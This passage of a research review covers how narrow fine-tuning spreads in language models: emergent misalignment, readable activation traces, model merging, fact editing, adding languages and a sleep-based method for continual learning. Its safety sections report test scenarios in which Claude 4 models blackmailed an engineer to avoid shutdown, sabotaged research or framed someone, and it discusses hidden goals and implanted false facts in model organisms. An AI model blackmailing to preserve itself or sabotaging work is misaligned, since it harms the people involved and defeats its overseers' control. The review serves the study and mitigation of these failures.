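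This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn the task first and become misaligned later. But the loss can keep falling after a model writes insecure code nearly every time, because the model is still becoming more confident in the exact wording of the examples. Much of the misalignment may come from this last stage of training, which does little to improve the model's performance on the task developers want it to learn.

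Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One version learned from the most upvoted answer to each question and another from the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Researchers who test only models trained on harmful examples may therefore blame the harmful content for damage that ordinary examples would also have done. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this by comparing each model with a version trained on secure code.

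### Lost safety training or a new habit?

Forgetting safety training does not seem to be the main cause of emergent misalignment. If narrow training only removed what a model had learned from safety training, the model would go back to answering as it did after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing models' harmlessness scores on the same questions before any safety training and after the narrow training. On two large sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores explained only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's. The average scores also usually differed. The two kinds of model need different prompts, which probably weakens the correlation.

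Inside the model, the changes look less narrow. Zhang and colleagues measured how training on a narrow behaviour shifted the model's activations on the training prompts, and found the 128 main patterns in these shifts. They then tried to rebuild the shifts on unrelated prompts using only those patterns. The similarity between the real and rebuilt shifts was 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The model had changed in much the same way whether or not the prompt was related to the training.

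Unrelated prompts also shifted more similarly when their original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. At the middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. Overlap between inputs also caused the forgetting in the two-weight model.

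### Traces in unrelated text

A narrowly trained model can show signs of its training even when it reads ordinary web text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hint at a secret word in a game, and one to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers.

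For each model, the researchers ran the original and trained versions on 10,000 passages of web text and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other. They averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then used Patchscope, which inserts activations into a simple prompt and records which words the model predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", although the web text was unrelated to finance. Across the groups of models, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training.

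Adding the average difference back to the activations makes the training topic much more obvious. With the difference added, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a cosy cat coffee for cat lovers.

Minder and colleagues also gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to guess what each model's training was about. When GPT-5 could also ask the model five questions, it identified the broad subject or purpose in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The traces therefore contain information that is hard to get by questioning the model.

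To find out what the trace does, they removed it and measured how well the models predicted text. Let a be an activation in the trained model, b the matching one in the original, and u the direction of the average difference, with length 1. They replaced a with

a + ((b − a) · u) u,

which restores the original value along that one direction and leaves everything else as training had made it. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the documents they had been trained on. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting unrelated text, so the trace had been hurting them there. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but restoring other directions had a similar effect on it, so the result for Gemma is unclear.

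Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring text about cakes whatever the prompt. The shared shift in Palit and colleagues' experiments arose in a similar way.

Mixing in ordinary web text reduces the trace, because leaning towards cakes then raises the loss on part of the training data. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 documents about false facts made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic. However, the mixing also made the models accept the false facts less fully. In the Llama model, 4,000 passages removed nearly all of the trace but clearly weakened acceptance of the false facts. Acceptance fell much less in the other two models.

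Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Safety researchers often study narrowly trained models as stand-ins for commercial ones, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. A method that finds a hidden goal in a model trained only on that goal could fail on a model that acquired the goal during broad training.

### When good behaviour stays narrow

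But developers often find that a behaviour they want does not spread far enough. Anthropic had used mostly ordinary conversations to train its Claude 4 models to be harmless. When tests put the models in fictional scenarios with tools and a goal, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that this happened mainly because the safety training had included almost no examples of tool use.

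They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very similar to the tests, with replies in which it behaved well. Later they tried replies that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving that way, and then conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

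| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar situations, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on near-copies of the tests could lower the rate, but the improvement stayed narrow. The advice data was much smaller and far less like the tests, yet it gave the best overall result on broader automated audits, which put the model in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar test situations, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

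The quality of the replies made a large difference. Claude drafted each reply in the advice data and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The effects of training on documents instead of conversations also carried over to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In their best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to cover blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

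In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence that training can generalise more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models, and mostly preserved general ability. But the agents tackled one problem at a time, often with several benchmarks for it. They had three for privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). These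 results are compatible with Lindsey's concern, because a method that reduces deception on a new test of deception has generalised less than one that also prevents blackmail.

### What decides how far a behaviour spreads

Part of the contrast arises because harmful behaviour causes concern if it reaches even a few unrelated questions, while good behaviour has to spread almost everywhere to count as a success. Harmful answers to 40% of general questions are alarming evidence of spread, but developers would say that a safety behaviour had failed to generalise if it appeared in only 40% of the situations that called for it.

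How much the examples require a model to change probably matters too. A chat model rarely gives dangerous medical advice, so examples of it have a high loss at first, and a shift towards harmful answers in general lowers that loss quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in about 78% of the blackmail-style tests. The first training set consisted of good replies that Claude had produced itself, so most were already fairly probable and training had little to change. Replies with explicit ethical reasoning were less like what the model would have written and had a larger effect.

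The examples may also differ in what they imply about the character giving the answers. Someone who knowingly gives patients dangerous advice is probably untrustworthy in other ways, whereas someone who declines to blackmail an engineer could be honest, afraid of being caught or following a rule about blackmail. Written reasons rule out some of these explanations, which may be why they helped. But Kutasov and colleagues' advice data also differed from their test-like data in subject, format and who faced the dilemma, so their results can't show how much the reasons alone helped.

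Both good and bad behaviour can depend on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a different name, so some of its good behaviour depended on the name Claude. Models trained to write insecure code for an educational purpose gave bad answers mainly when a prompt resembled their training. In both cases, testing the model in only one context would have given a misleading picture of how far the behaviour had spread.

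Good behaviour can spread too. When Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on safe financial advice, its answers to general questions improved. The training may only have undone a recent change, which could be easier than teaching good behaviour to a model that never had it. To test whether harmful behaviour spreads more easily, researchers could start with a model that behaves badly about half the time and train one copy on good advice and another on bad advice about the same questions. The good and bad answers would need to be equally long and equally probable under the starting model.

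## What happens when many behaviours are added to one model?

Teaching a model even a narrow behaviour slightly changes its activations on unrelated prompts. One change may be too small to matter, but many together can do serious damage, especially if they are large or push other outputs in the same direction.

### Adding task vectors

Researchers can combine changes without training one model on everything. They train copies of a model on different tasks and subtract the original weights θ₀ from the weights θᵢ of each copy. The difference,

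τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀,

is a *task vector*, with one number for every weight in the model. Adding several task vectors to the original gives a merged model,

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

where λ sets the strength of the change. As the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this works only if all the copies come from the same pretrained model.

In the two-weight model, vectors add without interfering when they are *orthogonal*, or at right angles. Both weights start at zero this time, and both tasks require the answer 1. Training on task A, which has the input (1, 0), gives the vector (1, 0). If task B has the input (0, 1), its vector is (0, 1). These two vectors are orthogonal, and their sum, (1, 1), gives the right answer to both tasks.

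If task B's input is (0.6, 0.8) instead, its vector is also (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with A's. The sum is (1.6, 0.8), and the merged model outputs 1.6 on both tasks. If B's input and vector are (−0.6, 0.8), the merged model outputs only 0.4 on both. Training on the two tasks together would avoid the error. In the first case, the weights (1, 0.5) give the correct output of 1 on both.

Small overlaps can build up. Suppose 50 other vectors each change the answer to task A by 0.02. If the changes all have the same sign, they add up to 1, which doubles the answer or reduces it to zero. If their signs are random, the total change is typically only about 0.14. In large networks, even orthogonal changes can interfere, because each layer feeds the next.

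Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method in a 2023 paper. In their early experiments, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), image classifiers that combined two task vectors kept 98.9% of the separate models' performance on those tasks, and classifiers that combined all eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight tasks reached 99.4%. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that the vectors combined well because they were nearly orthogonal, but did not test this. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether the angle between task vectors predicts interference, according to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

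### Merging language models

Larger tests on language models have been less encouraging. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random sets of 2 to 12 versions and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. With plain addition, scores rose as they merged more versions, but the average gain was generally less than 1%. Five other, more elaborate methods, some designed to reduce interference, brought no notable improvement. The results show that merging a dozen versions need not ruin a model, but the averages don't show whether the merged model kept each version's special skill.

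Some merges of only two models fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 84.4% and 81.8% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The merged model scored 22.0%. Its average on six benchmarks was 49.5%, compared with 68.0% for the model both were derived from.

Lee and colleagues examined 22 merges, and seven collapsed. All seven combined two models, whereas merges of six and eight models scored within 0.1 points of the original. But the larger merges also scaled down each model's task vector much more. Lee and colleagues averaged the task vectors and then, by default, divided the average by the number of models again, so each vector entered a merge of two at a quarter of its strength and a merge of eight at 1/64. The merge of eight may have been harmless because it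 kept very little of any of the eight models.

Their method also shrinks longer vectors to the length of the shortest. This probably explains why adding a third model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, to the Math and Coder pair made the merge harmless.

Lee and colleagues tried to predict collapse from the weights alone. They defined interference at each weight as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. If two models change a weight by 3 and −1, the interference is 5 − 1 = 4. With I as the average interference, K as the number of models and c as the strength applied to the averaged vectors, their score is

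c × √(I/K).

Five of the seven collapsed merges were above a threshold on this score, and none of the harmless ones were. Of 14 predictions made before testing, 12 were correct. The overall size of the changes predicted collapse about as well as the score did. Merges whose changes disagreed more in direction were, if anything, less likely to collapse. The size of the changes therefore seems to matter more than how much their directions differ, which fits Harmon and colleagues' suspicion that some of their merges failed because the weights had moved too far apart.

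A controlled experiment supports this. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the copies did no harm. They then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy got better at predicting text in its own field, but the merged model's average score was 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the original model.

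The repair method keeps about 0.1% of the averaged changes and shrinks those. It raised the Math and Coder merge's score to 67.8%, but shrinking the whole update to the same length, 2.2% of the original, gave 68.1%. Much of the repair therefore comes from moving the merged model back towards the original model, although the repaired model wrote code slightly better than the original.

Benchmarks can also miss interference. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) tested whether the effects of two task vectors on a model's outputs add up. If a token's score is 2 in the original model, 3 with a code vector and 4 with a safety vector, additive effects would give it a score of 5 with both. They measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from this prediction, as a share of their total change from the original model's probabilities.

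In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this share was about 6 points higher for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics when the prompts were about code, but there was no difference when they were about mathematics. The gap also depended on the prompt format. With one set of public code prompts, Zhu and colleagues found a gap of 6.9 points for the plain prompts, 0.3 in the instruction format used in training, and 12.5 in an unfamiliar chat format. A companion study attributes the small gap in the training format to a larger total change, not to less interference. A developer who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss the interference.

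### Repeated fact edits

Fact editing makes one small change after another to the same weights, so researchers can count how many changes a model tolerates. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat a table of weights W as a store that turns a key k, which represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value. The simplest edit that makes the table return a new value v is

W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

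For another fact with key k₂, this edit shifts the output by

(v − Wk) × (k · k₂)/(k · k).

The shift is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower can slightly alter what the model recalls about the Louvre. ROME and MEMIT use statistics from ordinary text to reduce this side effect, but they don't eliminate it.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found two reasons why such methods damage a model. The methods overfit the edited facts, and they make the numbers in the edited table grow disproportionately large, which gives the table too much influence on the model's output. The researchers' own method, ENCORE, stops each edit early and limits this growth.

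The table compares ENCORE with methods from three papers. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested medical edits, *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduced RoSE, and *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced RLEdit.

| Method | Most edits tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT, on a 3-billion-weight Llama | 50 | Severe loss on MMLU |
| RoSE, on Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | Editing score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40 |
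| RoSE, on Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | Editing score of 64.9%, still ahead of rival methods |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | No loss of general performance |
| RLEdit, on Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | Stable editing performance |

The limit on the number of edits depends on the method, and the better methods can handle hundreds of times as many edits as the older ones. The results also measure different things. The scores for RoSE and RLEdit mainly show whether the edits worked, while those for ROME, MEMIT and ENCORE show whether the model kept its other abilities.

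A model can lose some newly taught facts without losing general ability. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts in five batches, using stories and reasoning questions. Performance on earlier batches declined modestly as later ones were added, but MMLU scores did not fall.

### Updates that avoid old knowledge

One way to protect old knowledge is to remove from each update the part that would affect it. In the two-weight model, training on the new task pushed the weights from (0.5, 0.5) in the direction (1, 0), and the model forgot its old task. Removing the part of this push that lies along the old input, (1, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5). Moving the weights by twice that amount gives (1.5, −0.5), which is right for both tasks.

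AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge during fact edits by confining the edits to directions that this knowledge uses little. In *Beyond Memorization*, it preserved general knowledge much better than ROME and MEMIT. In *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editing methods, it also withstood repeated edits much better than ROME. But protection leaves fewer directions for new edits. The two-weight model has none left after two different inputs, and a large model has to leave some less-used directions unprotected.

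Other methods store edits outside the main weights and retrieve them when needed. In the UniEdit tests, the performance of one such method, GRACE, hardly declined even after many edits. But GRACE retrieved edits so rarely for related questions that the model answered those about as well as an unedited model. SERAC, which learns from examples when to use an edit, also held up well, and it handled related questions.

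Sparse memory is a compromise, in which a model has a large set of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a million such slots. For each batch of new text, they trained only the slots that the batch used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. The score for a slot is

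(its share of uses in the batch) × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text and b is how many of them used the slot. With 1,000 ordinary batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero, however often the new text uses it. A slot that accounts for 1% of uses in the new text and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.01 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.046.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time, training the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general factual questions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after full training. It learned the new facts at least as well as it did with those two methods. Training every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting, so the choice of slots matters as well as the memory layer.

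Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to standard open models and also reported less forgetting than with ordinary training.

### Adding languages

A new language requires a much larger change than a fact. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.2 billion tokens of each and no replay. Earlier work suggested that the first layers of such models process the input language, the middle layers work mostly in English and the last layers convert the result back. Their method, LayRA, therefore applies LoRA only to the first ten and last two layers, and also trains the tables that convert between tokens and activations.

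The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each row is a separate model with one new language.

| Language added | Method | New language | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | Full training | +3.4 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −15.1 |
| Galician | LayRA | +6.5 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Swahili | Full training | +6.2 | −2.0 | −6.9 | −14.8 |
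| Swahili | LayRA | +6.1 | −0.7 | −3.9 | −2.1 |
| Urdu | Full training | +3.3 | −5.0 | −16.5 | −13.1 |
| Urdu | LayRA | +4.5 | +2.2 | −7.5 | −7.0 |

Full training left accuracy in Hindi close to the 33% expected from guessing. LayRA prevented most of the loss for Galician, which resembles the Spanish and Portuguese that Llama already supports. Urdu did worse although it is closely related to Hindi, probably because Llama breaks Urdu script into many tiny tokens.

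LayRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA was smaller. When the new language was Swahili, ordinary LoRA gained 8.5 points in Swahili but lost 3.7 in Hindi and 2.5 in Spanish.

Owodunni and Kumar then added Galician and Swahili to one model. This table shows the gains over the original Llama on the same test and on a second test, in which the model must identify the right ending to a story.

| Order of training | Swahili, sentences | Galician, sentences | Swahili, stories | Galician, stories |
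|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language per model | +6.1 | +6.5 | +7.9 | +5.4 |
| Swahili, then Galician | +3.7 | +7.3 | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| Galician, then Swahili | +4.6 | +4.4 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Separate models, averaged | +4.3 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Both languages together | +4.5 | +8.5 | +6.3 | +5.5 |

After a second round of training, the model had lost between about a third and four-fifths of its gain in the first language. It also fell short in the second language, partly because the method applied the second update at half strength. Training on both languages together worked best overall, but it requires all the data at the start.

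### Google's sleep framework

Google researchers have proposed adding new weights as a model learns. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes catastrophic forgetting to limited capacity. Its method alternates between a "wake" phase, in which the model takes in new text, and a "sleep" phase, in which it works only with what it has already learned. Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents the method as a way for deployed models to keep learning new facts.

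The model has a chain of memory blocks, some of which change often and others rarely. Before a fast block changes, the system calculates the block's update without applying it, and adds a small set of low-rank weights to the next, slower block. It trains only these new weights, so that the model gives the same outputs with the update as it did without it. It then applies the update and clears the temporary additions from the fast block.

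In a further stage, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice texts. The system trains a copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the model if the copy improves.

In the clearest test of retention, the model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages it had not seen in pretraining. With three consolidation stages, it nearly matched the scores it had reached when learning each language alone. A model that relied only on examples in its prompt fell most of the way back to its original level, and supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one language.

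In another experiment, a model learned the contents of 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing the passages. It got 46.2% right, compared with 31.9% before training and 43.2% with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training data. Without dreaming, the score was 36.2%. With one passage at a time, the full method scored 48.9%, only 2.7 points higher than with all 200 together. But the model learned all 200 in a single training run, so this result doesn't show how much it would keep over 200 rounds.

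It is also unclear how much the extra weights help, because replay alone stopped the small four-task network from forgetting. Sleep also trains a model to reproduce its earlier outputs, which could account for much of the benefit. When Behrouz and colleagues left out the added weights, the score on competition math problems fell only from 79.2% to 78.2%. But that test measures reasoning, and the extra weights could matter more for retention. Running the two-language test with and without them, then repeating the comparison with dozens of languages, would show whether they do.
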